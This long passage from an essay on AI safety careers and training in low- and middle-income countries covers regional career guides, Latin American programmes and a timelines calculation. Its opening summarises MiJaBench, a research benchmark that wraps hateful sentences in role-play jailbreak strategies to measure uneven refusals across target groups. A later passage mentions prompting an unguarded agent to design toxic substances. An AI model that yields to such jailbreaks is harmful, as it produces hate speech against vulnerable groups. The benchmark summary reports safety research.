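Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, studied a related problem, whether models protect all kinds of people equally. *Safety Is Not Universal* describes the benchmark they built, MiJaBench. They started with 2,000 hateful sentences about each target group, covering 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese (16 different groups in all). They paired each sentence with a fictional scenario and one of four strategies for getting round a model's safeguards, such as giving the model a role to play. A large language model then combined the parts into a single request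 for hateful text. After discarding 39 faulty requests, the team had 43,961.

They sent all of these to 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Three models, including one of the 14 being tested, classified each answer as a refusal or not by majority vote. The result agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 answers.

Within a single model, the refusal rate varied by up to 42% depending on the group attacked. In English, models refused attacks on Black people about 12 percentage points more often than average, and attacks on disabled people about 8 points less often. Larger models refused more attacks overall but had wider gaps between groups. The smallest Qwen model refused 2% of attacks and the largest 16%, but the largest model's rate ranged from 7% for attacks on people with mental disabilities to 31% for attacks on Black people.

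Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorise which groups to protect instead of learning a general idea of harm. To see whether a model could learn one, they trained a small Llama model to refuse attacks, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its refusal rate for attacks on Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%.

Both findings need some caution. The hateful sentences differed for each group, so part of the gap between groups may come from milder wording for some of them. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the retrained Llama learned to recognise hatred of any group or just began to refuse more of everything. Adding harmless requests about the same groups would settle this, and would make a good student project. The models are also old by now. The two commercial ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

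The case for Latin America as a place where safety training fails rests more on Quechua and Guaraní than on Spanish and Portuguese, the languages most of its researchers speak. MiJaBench does not show that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese. The gap between Black and disabled people was about 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Portuguese is not short of training text either. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a study of what models know about Latin American culture, treats both Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource languages. One model in that study, Mistral-large, scored 84.3% in Portuguese and 83.0% on the same material in English.

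### How much of an advantage native speakers have

The Goiás team had good reasons to work in its own language. It used sentences written for Portuguese instead of translating English ones, because the meaning of an insult often depends on local history. A slur about watermelons that any American would recognise means nothing in Portuguese. Two native speakers of Portuguese also helped check the results, and found that 97% of the Portuguese requests in a sample targeted the intended group.

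But a language model wrote the requests and models judged the answers. The models' majority vote agreed with humans almost as often in Portuguese (89.6%) as in English (91.3%). A team in London could have run most of the experiment and hired two Brazilians to check it. Native speakers have a larger advantage when the hard part is knowing what counts as harm. Banerjee and colleagues describe small and medium models whose answers passed ordinary tests for toxic language, but annotators from the cultures concerned judged some of the answers insensitive or harmful in ways a translator might have missed.

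The advantage also depends on which languages a person speaks. Trang's Vietnamese helps her less than she might expect, because XThreatBench classes it as high-resource. Dilnoza, the database manager in Tashkent, can read sentences that switch between Uzbek and Russian, which few safety researchers can do. A Spanish-speaking graduate in Lima who has never learned Quechua has no special advantage in testing models in that language.

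Some people worry that this kind of work will confine them to local topics. If funders and employers see a researcher from Nairobi as the person who tests Kiswahili, they may not think of her for a project on how models deceive their supervisors. In Apart's Global South hackathon, judges recognised five Colombian projects, four from the Bogotá hub and one from Cali. Three had Colombian subjects, such as drone attacks by armed groups. The other two studied general problems, namely which steps in a model's reasoning lead to biased answers and why models refuse less reliably when they act as agents. Members of the Buenos Aires hub also publish on general problems, such as monitoring models' reasoning. Five projects are a small sample, but they show that newcomers can work on both local and general topics.

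The way a researcher frames a question also affects who will be interested in the answer. A test of whether one model produces hate speech in Portuguese interests people who use that model in Brazil. The researcher could instead use Portuguese to test whether refusals carry over to groups or languages missing from the training data, a question that interests anyone who trains a model. This broader question also fits the usual advice to put global problems first.

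### Present harms and extinction

Researchers choosing a topic in an LMIC also have to take a position, or at least have an answer ready, in a long dispute over priorities. Critics who follow the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that concern with human extinction draws attention, money and legitimacy away from the harm AI systems already do to marginalised people. They see it as the preoccupation of a small circle around Silicon Valley. The criticism has particular force in Latin America, where most public debate about AI concerns bias, jobs, surveillance and foreign control of data. Faulty software in a Recife welfare office, for example, could cause a family to lose its benefits today.

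One reply is that the two concerns meet in the gradual loss of human influence, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argue that governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, governments and companies need people less, and people lose the means to make them listen. This could happen without a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, and each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

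The map's author thinks this will sound familiar in Latin America, where writers have long described how countries lose control of their own decisions by depending on foreign capital and technology. If a ministry runs its tax office on a foreign AI model and lets its own experts go, it may be unable to change course ten years later. People worried about either sovereignty or superintelligence could object to that arrangement.

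The reply shows that the subjects overlap, but it contains no guidance on how to divide a budget between a test for dangerous capabilities and an audit of the welfare office. It is also less useful to technical researchers, because most of its remedies concern ownership, taxation and political power.

Concern with extinction displaces other work only if the money and people would otherwise have gone to that work. If a researcher turned down a grant from a foundation that funds only catastrophic risks, the foundation would probably spend the money on another catastrophic risk, so the audit in Recife would gain nothing. People are easier to divert than money. If a country has fifty people who can audit an AI system and foreign fellowships hire ten of them for other work, audits lose a fifth of their potential staff. The critique is therefore stronger for people than for money, especially in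 countries with few trained people.

Some African researchers do not accept the division. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports on a webinar where speakers discussed biased models, election interference and biological weapons together. Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described prompting an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances, and argued against waiting for a disaster before acting. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", and called for an African AI safety institute. Work on low-resource languages fits this view, because the weakness that lets a model insult a minority in mixed Hindi and English may also let it help someone make a poison.

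### Which course suits whom

Joining an institution in the Global North is usually best for someone with an offer from a good mentor and a realistic way to stay after the fellowship. It is also best for anyone whose research question requires access to a company's unreleased model or its training process. It suits people less well if they want a government post that requires citizenship, or if relatives need them at home. Anyone who moves should first have enough savings to turn down capabilities jobs for a few months.

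Building separate capacity suits people who already have institutional support, such as a lecturer with a permanent post or an engineer whom CENIA would pay. They need funding that can survive a change of government. They also need a specific safety task, because developing a model regionally does not make it safe. This is the hardest option for a 22-year-old without a mentor, because she would have to create the institution she needs to learn from.

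Adapting Northern methods makes most sense for someone who will stay in their home country, at least for now, and who knows a language or setting that existing tests cover badly. The research question should matter to people who have no interest in that country, and at least one of them should have agreed to read the result. Dilnoza could keep her job and test part-time whether safeguards hold when users mix Uzbek and Russian. Trang's Vietnamese gives her less of an advantage and she has no children to move, so she would probably learn more in Berkeley, if she gets a place there.

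## Writing a career guide for one region

Whether someone should move abroad depends on details such as their salary and children. The writer of a career guide has to advise hundreds of people without knowing these details, so most writers picture a typical reader, who in general guides usually lives in a rich country. A regional guide can have a different typical reader, but someone first has to find out what that reader can afford and which programmes will accept them.

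### What general guides take for granted

80,000 Hours advises people who want a machine-learning PhD to get research experience first, either through internships at places such as Carnegie Mellon and Imperial College London or by asking researchers at their own university whether they need help. This is easier for a student in Pittsburgh than for one in Kampala, who needs a visa for the internships and may have no machine-learning group at their university. 80,000 Hours also warns that it may take a year or two as a research assistant to get enough publications and references for a PhD application.

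General guides also assume that readers have savings. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. Its writer works from Christchurch, regularly travels to meet people, and recommends going to San Francisco or London, which New Zealanders can visit without a visa. A year without pay would cost Trang $8,400, not including airfare.

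80,000 Hours generally recommends a quantitative degree, but students in India may not be able to choose their subject, because marks in entrance or school-leaving exams largely decide what they can study. A guide for Indians needs to include a route into AI safety for someone who studied civil engineering because of their marks.

Translating a career guide removes only the language barrier. The 80,000 Hours review exists in Spanish, but its links lead to English pages, and a reader in Lima still gets advice about internships in Pittsburgh.

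Questions on forums show what information readers lack. In *Mid-Career Transition into High-Impact Roles from South Asia*, someone with more than 13 years in finance and energy asked whether organisations that advertise "remote" jobs really hire people in Asia, given time zones and tax rules. Answering that requires asking the employers.

### The guide for people from LMICs

One guide is meant for readers in all LMICs. Its authors, who come from India, Malaysia and Colombia, wrote it for people interested in effective altruism, so it covers charities and local research as well as AI. They call their conclusions tentative and say they disagreed among themselves.

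Their default advice to newcomers is to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that open later jobs. They argue that productivity in most fields peaks between 40 and 50, so skills gained early are useful for decades. The skills also remain useful if someone leaves the movement. Newcomers who start projects before they understand the ideas may do harm, for example by damaging the movement's reputation in a country where nobody had heard of it.

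The authors make two exceptions. People who already have enough career capital should start direct work. People who can't afford to study full-time should take a salaried job in a related area and learn on the side, which is roughly what Trang is doing. The authors think funders should do more to pay for that learning.

They also advise putting global causes before local ones. They argue that the best options can be 10 to 100 times better than average, and that there is no reason to expect the world's most important problem to be in one's own country, particularly outside the poorest countries. They add that people from LMICs would improve decisions at organisations run mostly by white men from rich countries.

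Someone with unusual local knowledge or contacts may still do more at home, especially in a country as large as India, China or Brazil, where a policy can reach hundreds of millions of people. Global problems such as pandemics also need local work, but the authors would still choose the global problem first and then ask what their own country is well placed to do about it. Dilnoza's tests in mixed Uzbek and Russian would follow this order.

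The advice is weak because a ranking of causes leaves out the chance of getting a job. Among the most impactful jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, a forum reader once counted 15 in LMICs and 336 in richer countries. Suppose a job abroad would do ten times as much good as a local one, but Trang has a 3% chance of getting the first and a 60% chance of getting the second. The local job is then worth twice as much in expectation (0.6 against 0.3). She should still apply for both if she can, since an application takes only a few evenings. The calculation matters more when she chooses what to train for, because years spent preparing for a job abroad may not help her get the local one.

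Another reason not to start by organising a local group, according to one commenter, is that thriving communities outside the hubs often have a few people who did direct work first and then advised others at home. This is plausible, since those people can explain how they were hired. But the commenter was describing communities that had succeeded, and others may have waited for help from emigrants who never got in touch.

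The authors are also cautious about guides like their own. They recommend local career advising only for mature groups, because poor research can lead people into useless or harmful careers. They think such advice depends on research into local priorities, and for that research they cite a Malaysian organiser's criteria, which include more than 100 hours of research time over more than six months and a record of finishing projects of that length.

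### The Singapore guide

A guide to technical alignment research in Singapore took its author roughly 100 hours, 40% on whether the field was worth entering there and 60% on how to enter it. The author held two formal interviews and sent a draft to local AI researchers for comment. Singapore is rich, so readers can learn little from the guide about opportunities in Vietnam or Kenya, but the method would work in either country.

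The first part gives the case for and against doing this research in Singapore. The government was putting S$500 million into AI research, including S$150 million for a body that funds work on safe AI, among other things. But Singapore produced only 16 of the most cited 1% of AI publications in 2019, compared with 1,897 for the United States. The author concludes that people who can work in a country with stronger AI research will probably achieve more there, and that the guide is mainly for those who can't leave.

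The second part is specific enough to act on. It names three research groups and describes their work. For one robotics group at the National University of Singapore, it gives the size (three postdoctoral researchers and five PhD students) and the requirements for applicants (probability theory, linear algebra and a real interest in how people and robots interact). It also lists PhD scholarships worth S$5,000 a month, slightly more than a typical new computer science graduate earned, and notes that some government jobs are open only to citizens.

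The author is not an AI researcher and admits being unable to identify the best supervisors, which is what an applicant most needs to know. Two interviews are too few to judge this. Asking every PhD student in the three groups how often they meet their supervisor would have taken perhaps ten more hours.

Readers found mistakes that had not come up in the interviews. The guide cited three well-known researchers in support of short-term work on AI capabilities. One of them commented that he had written nothing supporting it, and the author reread the sources, agreed and rewrote the passage. Another reader pointed out that the United States had blacklisted SenseTime, one of the guide's recommended employers, over surveillance in Xinjiang. The author saved that point for a future draft. The guide also wrongly describes the quota for the H-1B1, a US work visa for Singaporeans and Chileans, as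 higher than the H-1B's. The quota is far smaller, but places are much easier to get because few people apply.

### Later guides, promised and delivered

The first draft of a career guide for the Philippines called AI safety a pressing problem but did not recommend it as a career. Brian, who wrote the draft, explains in *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research* that the work seemed to require a PhD abroad, and he had never heard of a Filipino with one in computer science. He then found three on LinkedIn who had taken or were taking such PhDs, and decided to make the article more encouraging. He had not yet interviewed any of them, or any AI expert.

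A commenter told Brian that most of his advice would apply to anyone outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, and that Filipinos were only about 1% of those people. Brian replied that he would consider a version for all LMICs. A wider guide would have more readers, but it could not include the three names on LinkedIn that changed his mind.

When the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) announced its launch in June 2025, it promised a hub with career guides and learning paths "in the coming months". Its online launch drew 64 people, according to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*. In December, the announcement was still the newest forum post by Fernando Avalos, one of the organisers. In March 2026, the LANAIS "about" page listed eleven people in six countries and described the network's mission, but contained no career guide. The hub may exist elsewhere, but not where a newcomer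 would look first.

LANAIS also promised a map of the region's organisations. The Brazilian researcher's 2026 map, *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, would save the writer of a guide weeks of work. It covers training, technical research, regulation and funding separately, and notes which programmes have closed. But it is written for people who already know the field and gives no steps for joining it.

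The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) comes closer to a working guide. Its website, in Spanish and English, describes a path that starts with a chat group, continues with a 13-week course and weekly practice, and leads to a six-month research programme with a stipend. BAISH is also testing a tool that reads members' CVs and alerts them when a suitable job, grant or programme appears. If it works, members will not have to rely on a list that may be out of date.

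Brazil's *TrilhAI* is a free platform that brings together courses, scholarships and career options in responsible AI, a much wider subject than technical safety.

Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* announced an eight-to-ten-week course for students and young professionals in 2024. The education site Canvas Classes sets out a path for Indian students to a job testing AI models, starting in the last year of school. It recommends two years of mathematics and programming, reproducing two or three evaluation methods in the third year, and having four or five public projects by the end of the fourth. It also divides colleges into "stretch" and "realistic" choices. The site is not an authority on AI safety and does not explain how it chose these numbers, but it accounts for Indian admissions, which most guides do not.

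*Careers in AI Safety*, an undated page about Southeast Asia, says that Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in its region for AI and that several Vietnamese institutions teach responsible AI. It lists four types of work, from technical research to fighting misinformation, but doesn't name any programmes that readers could apply to.

In Nigeria, the guide is a free online course, ASH Nigeria's *APEx Programme*. It lasts four weeks, with an optional extra week for people new to AI, and takes four to five hours a week. Participants compare types of work, list their own skills and write a personal plan, which they then present to the group. The third week includes what ASH Nigeria calls an honest assessment of readiness and skill gaps. A facilitator can tell someone that their plan is unrealistic, which a written guide cannot do. Only enrolled participants can open the weekly documents,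 though ASH Nigeria could publish the reading lists at no cost. The organisation, founded in 2025, was also still looking for money for its first year, so anyone outside a cohort may have to wait.

### How to write a guide, step by step

A regional career guide needs a narrowly defined reader. "People in Southeast Asia" is too broad, because a working programmer in Vietnam and a PhD student in Singapore need different advice. "Programmers in Vietnam who have a job, read English and cannot go more than three months without pay" is specific enough for the writer to decide what to include. A second guide can serve students.

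**A regional guide should draw on interviews with people who got in and people who gave up.** Ten of each would be a good start. The second group is harder to find, but programmes could forward an invitation to applicants they rejected. Rika, a Filipina who now recruits for the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain, has written about her own career because she thinks such stories from LMICs are rarely shared. One reader suggested that she add where she had been unusually lucky. Every interview should cover this, so that readers can tell what they could copy, such as a study plan, from what depended on luck, such as having an uncle in London.

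**A regional guide should list open programmes and who can apply.** The directory entry for the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* in Cape Town is a good model. It gives the length (three months), the stipend ($3,000 a month) and the extras, including private accommodation and meals on workdays. It also states that foreigners need a visitor visa, which the programme will not sponsor. The writer of a guide would only have to add what that means for someone with a Vietnamese passport. The writer could start from the public *Fellowships List*, which covers more than 60 programmes and can be filtered by location, pay and eligibility.

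**A regional guide should convert the stipends and prices at each step into local pay.** The Cape Town stipend comes to $9,000, or almost 13 months of Trang's salary. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* puts the cost of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, at 22% of income per person in South Africa and 75% in Kenya. The comparison is useful, but the figures look wrong, since three quarters of an average Kenyan's yearly income would not buy an A100. A writer should check such figures against a shop's price.

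A regional career guide should state the odds of success. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* uses a simple model to show how advisers can honestly recommend career changes that mostly fail. The field gains if many people try and a few excellent ones succeed, even though most lose time and money. The later version, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, argues that the problem is worst for mid-career professionals, who give up the most. Rao, an organiser in Johannesburg, wrote that advice to "pursue a high-impact career" can feel like gaslighting when hundreds or thousands of people see the same openings and applicants are rejected without feedback.

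Rough odds are still useful. If Trang has a 6% chance at each of ten fellowships and the results are independent, she has a 46% chance of at least one offer. Her true chance is probably lower, as it was for people who applied to several SPAR projects. If each application takes 22 hours, as one applicant's did for MATS, ten would take 22 weeks of her spare time. A guide with those two numbers would help her more than the claim in *Careers in AI Safety* that demand for safety professionals has more than tripled since 2022, which leaves out how many people want the jobs.

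**A guide needs a revision date.** 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists its review as updated in 2024, but the review still has a salary figure from 2020 and a 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. Deadlines and visa terms go out of date much faster than advice on choosing a mentor, so it makes sense to keep them on a separate page with the date of the last check. Robertson, who helps run the directory site AISafety.com, has publicly committed to a minimum maintenance schedule for its lists. If a regional guide had 40 programmes, checking each for 15 minutes twice a year would take 20 hours a year, a fifth of the time it took to write the Singapore guide.

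The table applies these steps to the three written guides that cover a whole country or more.

| Step | Guide for LMICs | Singapore guide | *Careers in AI Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone from an LMIC interested in effective altruism | People in Singapore considering technical research | Engineers and researchers in Southeast Asia |
| Interviews | Discussions among the authors | Two, plus comments on a draft | None mentioned |
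| Programmes and eligibility | Organisations to contact, few conditions | Labs, employers and scholarships, some with citizenship rules | None |
| Prices | None | Scholarship pay | None |
| Odds | None | None | None |
| Revision date | None | A "future draft", without a date | None |

The Singapore guide is the best of the three but has the narrowest readership. None of the guides gives the odds of getting into a programme. A writer can work out some of these odds in an afternoon from the application figures that MATS, SPAR and ARENA publish, though the figures are not broken down by country.

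### Career capital and short timelines

Advice to spend years building skills assumes that the skills will still be useful when the training ends. Trang is 25, so the peak in productivity described in the LMIC guide would come in the 2040s. 80,000 Hours says that building skills may take several years and that a PhD takes four to six. A student who started a PhD in September 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033.

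Some forecasters now expect the field to change completely before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

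80,000 Hours argues that AI timelines should not matter much to someone considering a PhD, because forecasts are very uncertain and the right job and a good supervisor matter more than a few years' delay. Students can also do useful research during a PhD and drop out if the evidence changes. But 80,000 Hours wrote this advice when it considered transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s. Dropping out is also harder for foreign students, whose right to stay in the country usually depends on being enrolled.

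A rough calculation shows how the disagreement depends on how long human research stays useful and how much its final years matter. Suppose Trang can do small projects from January 2027, worth 1 unit a year, or train for four years and then do work worth 3 units a year. If human research stays useful until the end of 2040, starting now produces 14 units and training first produces 30. If it stays useful only until the end of 2028, starting now produces 2 units and training first produces none. Training first is therefore better unless Trang is at least 89% sure of the short timeline. But work done just before human research stops being useful may matter far more than work in an ordinary year. If it counts eight times as much, the threshold falls to 50%, which is within the range the AI Futures Project gives for a similar date.

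These numbers are invented, and real choices are less stark because people learn from projects and produce research while they train. The threshold depends mostly on how much a beginner's early work is worth. If Trang's first projects would help nobody, short timelines don't justify rushing into them.

AI is also changing which skills are worth building. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Someone who plans to spend three years learning to devise such fixes may be preparing for work that AI already does better.

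All ten failures could be measured, however, and somebody has to work out what to measure before agents can improve the score. Dilnoza could start this year by defining what a harmful answer looks like in a mixture of Uzbek and Russian, collecting examples and checking whether an agent's fix works or only makes the model refuse everything. If she could pay for agents, they would also give her some of the engineering help that a researcher in Berkeley gets from colleagues.

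The LMIC guide's advice is therefore still worth keeping, with some changes. Its warning about haste applies mainly to people who would found organisations or represent the movement in public, and publishing a small benchmark carries little of that risk. Its exception for people who already have enough career capital now covers many more readers, including most working programmers. For them, a six-week project alongside a job is a better first step than another year of courses. A PhD still makes sense for someone with a good supervisor, a useful topic and full funding, because it pays for research from the first year. A self-funded master's degree that leads to safety work only in 2030 is much harder to justify.

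### Whether a guide has changed a career

None of these guides includes a count of readers who changed jobs because of it. The nearest evidence is a few personal accounts, and most of their writers credit something other than a guide. *First impressions of the EA AI safety ecosystem* is by someone who works in business software in Bangalore and had about three months' contact with the field before finishing a career bootcamp in June 2026. The writer thinks that finding the same opportunities without the bootcamp would have taken much longer, but struggled to keep up the momentum afterwards and was still asking for resources for people from outside the West.

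Avalos, the LANAIS organiser, lists a conference, two online courses and career coaching from 80,000 Hours on his forum profile, and now works as a research engineer at an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks. The guides recommend this path. But he might have got the job without the coaching, and people who took the same steps and found no job are less likely to list them on a profile.

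A guide may also have only a small effect. In the survey of Australia and New Zealand, people rated difficulty finding career advice as a much smaller barrier than the lack of mentors and local jobs. Advice may be scarcer in Tashkent than in Sydney, but a guide cannot supply a mentor in either city. It can more easily prevent a bad decision, such as quitting a job for a fellowship that does not accept the person's nationality, though nobody would hear about those cases unless the writer asked readers.

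Surveying readers would take little effort. The writer could invite them to leave an email address and their current plan before they open the guide, then write to them six months later to ask what they applied for and what they decided against. If 200 people signed up and 80 replied, the writer could not prove from their answers that the guide had caused anything, but would learn which pages people had used and which programmes had rejected them, in time for the next revision.

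## Starting a training programme: the record in Latin America

A training programme can provide mentors and people to work with, which a career guide cannot. Latin Americans have started several training programmes in AI safety since 2022, but two of the best known have closed. The region's largest community is now in Buenos Aires, where the organisers began later and with far less money.

### Three phases and the advice drawn from them

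In 2023, a Brazilian organiser described how starting these programmes had changed within about a year. The account draws on Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian university students, and on conversations with dozens of organisers in other LMICs.

Until November 2022, funders readily paid for experiments. Generalists from the EA movement started projects in countries that had no AI safety researchers, and mistakes seemed to have few consequences. Making the case for AI safety was harder, because organisers usually presented AI as a threat to future generations, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, to audiences with more urgent problems. Many organisers felt uneasy about this and preferred to lead with other EA causes.

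Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Its money disappeared, and other funders became slower and more cautious for a while. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment in the movement made matters worse. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers that AI safety work was cult-like and lacked rigour. Some projects ended because funding arrived only after their organisers, who had family bills to pay, had moved on. During these months, the Brazilian organiser wrote two memos urging colleagues to slow down.

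AI safety became a respectable subject from March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Brazilian national news covered the risk of human extinction from AI. Funding returned gradually, for projects that met a higher standard. The main danger was now a bad first impression, because an official disappointed by one meeting with amateurs could turn to other groups offering advice on AI and might never come back.

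The organiser therefore advises newcomers to start with a small educational project, such as training a few colleagues, and not to advertise it widely at first. They should show their plans to experienced people early. In many LMICs, people are not used to asking for criticism of unfinished work and may think it riskier than it is. Only organisers with a track record and good feedback should approach senior officials. A later proposal for a twelve-week mentoring programme for Latin Americans fits this advice. The programme would begin with seven mentors, and the proposal asked readers about similar programmes that had failed.

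The account also lists ways a programme can do harm. Clumsy organisers can make serious people dismiss the subject ("poisoning the well"). A government that hears how powerful AI may become could decide to catch up with the leaders instead of making AI safer. Participants may take jobs in capabilities research. The most talented might have found a fellowship abroad anyway, in which case the programme changed little for them. Too much weak research makes good work harder to find. One reader thought the worry about speeding up AI was out of date because everyone had already heard of AI, and the organiser partly agreed.

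The organiser admits that this caution could be a mistake. Public interest might fade, and whoever speaks first may shape the debate. Training people for AI safety might also do more harm than good by speeding up AI development, in which case even careful growth would be wrong. And LMICs differ so much that advice based on Brazil may not apply elsewhere.

The case for moving faster looks stronger three years later. Peru has had binding AI rules since 2025, and lawmakers in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia have proposed bills modelled on the EU's AI Act. According to the 2026 map of AI safety work in Latin America, none of these texts sets a threshold for computing power or contains a provision on losing control of AI. Organisers who spent two or three years building a track record missed much of the drafting. But beginners might not have secured such provisions either, and some would have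 made the bad impression that the organiser feared.

The advice about officials also seems too strict for small requests, since inviting one to a weekend event is much less risky than asking one to amend a law. Before the Bogotá hackathon in 2026, the organiser, who had never attended a hackathon, announced that a Colombian congressman who had co-written a bill on autonomous weapons would take part. The congressman cancelled, but his name may have attracted applicants, and there was no obvious damage.

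### Five kinds of programme

The amounts for the first four programmes in the table are published grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). These grants may also have paid for staff and other activities. The amount for Bogotá is the cost of the event, excluding the organiser's time.

| Programme | Form | Length | Selection | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Residential camp | Once a year, in summer | Talented university students | $953,662 in two grants | Trained students, some of whom started or joined local groups |
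| AI Futures Fellowship, Mexico City | University fellowship | Eight weeks | Students to postdocs, from any country | $390,155 | Usually a research report from each fellow |
| Carreras con Impacto, online | Course, then mentoring | 8 or 16 hours, then 14 weeks | 351 of 1,449 applicants, then 10 of 62 proposals | $189,000 | Ten projects, three of them on AI |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | Part-time paid scholarship | Six months | Advanced students: six in the first round, 15 in the second | $77,000 | Supervised research projects |
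| Bogotá hub | Hackathon site | One weekend | About 60 of 179 applicants, of whom 33 came | $3,430 | Eleven reports |

A camp gives organisers the full attention of people who might never attend a weekly class. FGV, a Brazilian university, sent seven students to an edition of Condor Camp that focused on AI safety. Two others from FGV who had attended earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and one as a facilitator. The students also went to a Latin American effective altruism conference. Afterwards they returned to their universities, so Condor needed other ways to keep them involved. It supported impactRIO, a student group that started in Rio de Janeiro in July 2023 and remained an unofficial university club. It also worked with ML4Good, which runs intensive AI safety courses, on a ten-day bootcamp for people in Brazil and nearby countries who could already code.

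*Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (Aristizábal and Fernandez, 2023) invited applicants from all over the world to spend January and February 2024 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City. Fellows did not need any experience in machine learning. Each agreed on a project with a mentor, who received $1,000 for about an hour a week over the two months. That is roughly $125 an hour, a sign that mentors were scarce even though they could work remotely.

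Online courses reach more people, but few participants go on to do research. Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") teaches Latin American students in Spanish about catastrophic risks, including pandemics and nuclear war. About 236 of the 351 people it accepted finished the course. Students then submitted 62 project proposals, of which ten got a mentor, or about one for every 145 applicants to the programme. Each of these ten projects took at least 140 hours. Most applicants came from outside EA, so the programme reached people a local EA group would have missed. Eight of eleven mentees (72.7%) later said they would not have done their project without the programme.

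Fernando Avalos and Jose Gelves carried out two of the programme's three AI projects. Avalos reproduced a method for breaking down what happens inside language models, and Gelves studied an American scheme for sharing computing resources with researchers. They later co-founded an AI safety group in Colombia. Gelves also organised a hackathon hub in Bogotá and wrote *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. Avalos has since died, and Gelves dedicated the piece to his memory.

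In Buenos Aires, newcomers can start with BAISH's 13-week course, which takes about five hours a week. BAISH requires good English, so the course excludes some people Carreras con Impacto could teach. Those who want to do research can then apply to AISAR (AI Safety Argentina). According to BAISH's *Our Programs*, AISAR pays $600 a month for 20 hours of research a week and covers computing costs. Over six months, or 520 hours, the stipend works out to about $7 an hour, which is too little to live on alone but perhaps enough to replace a part-time job.

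AISAR matches students with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, according to *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) by Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants. If the $77,000 paid only for the first six scholars, each cost almost $13,000, including a $3,600 stipend. Meeting online also lets AISAR bring in senior people it could not afford to hire. In November 2025, a specialist from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave an online talk about a $70 million safety programme, as announced in Martinez Suñé's *Seminario AISAR* (2025).

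A hackathon is the cheapest format per person and requires the least from participants. In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who attended submitted a report, most of them with no earlier experience of AI safety research. Applicants had to name a problem and describe how they would start working on it. Gelves thinks the answers predict good work better than credentials do, although one weekend is limited evidence. The hub accepted 50% more people than it had places for, which turned out to be sensible because only 33 of about 60 came.

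Bogotá teams received four of the hackathon's 13 prizes and honourable mentions. The Buenos Aires site submitted seven projects and received none, even though it drew on the strongest community in the region. Awards from one weekend therefore seem to be a poor measure of how well a community trains people. The two Mexican sites, which Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, submitted 14 projects in total and also received none. Running two sites at once and including remote participants added to the organisers' work.

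Organisers with little money have to choose between reaching many people briefly and supporting a few for longer. Suppose the former supervisor of Lívia, the Brazilian researcher in Berkeley, has $3,600 to spend in Recife. That would pay for a weekend like Bogotá's for about 33 people, or one student's AISAR stipend for six months. If nobody in Recife knows about AI safety, the weekend is the better choice, because it would help find a student to support. Once three or four people come to the lab every week, another weekend would add less than a stipend that gives one of them time to finish a project.

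### Why two programmes closed while Buenos Aires grew

Neither Condor Camp nor the ITAM fellowship seems to have published its reasons for closing. The way each one worked offers some clues.

The fellowship in Mexico City may have lacked the means to last. Open Philanthropy made its grant to one person, Angela Aristizábal, for a programme that ITAM would host. The fellows worked in an office in La Condesa, and *Visit Mexico City in January and February* explains that visiting researchers could also get a desk there. The two months were probably lively, but many of the fellows and mentors would have gone home when the programme ended, so a Mexican student who became interested in March would have had no weekly meeting to attend.

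Condor lasted longer and had more money, but it relied on a small team. Araujo, one of its founders, went to work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and became an adviser to the camp. Another team member left during work on a South African camp in late 2024, according to Condor's director, Medina. Between camps, someone has to raise the next grant, find a venue and choose the students, so one refused application or one departure can mean the next camp does not happen. It is not publicly known whether Condor closed for lack of money, people or interest.

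BAISH built its programme around regular meetings in Buenos Aires. It holds a course on Fridays, a workshop on Tuesdays in which participants reproduce recent research in code, and a paper club every other Thursday. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow* reports that 50 to 80 people usually come to its monthly social events, about half of them for the first time. A student who hears about AI safety during the term can therefore find something to join within weeks, while a Condor applicant who missed the deadline had to wait a year.

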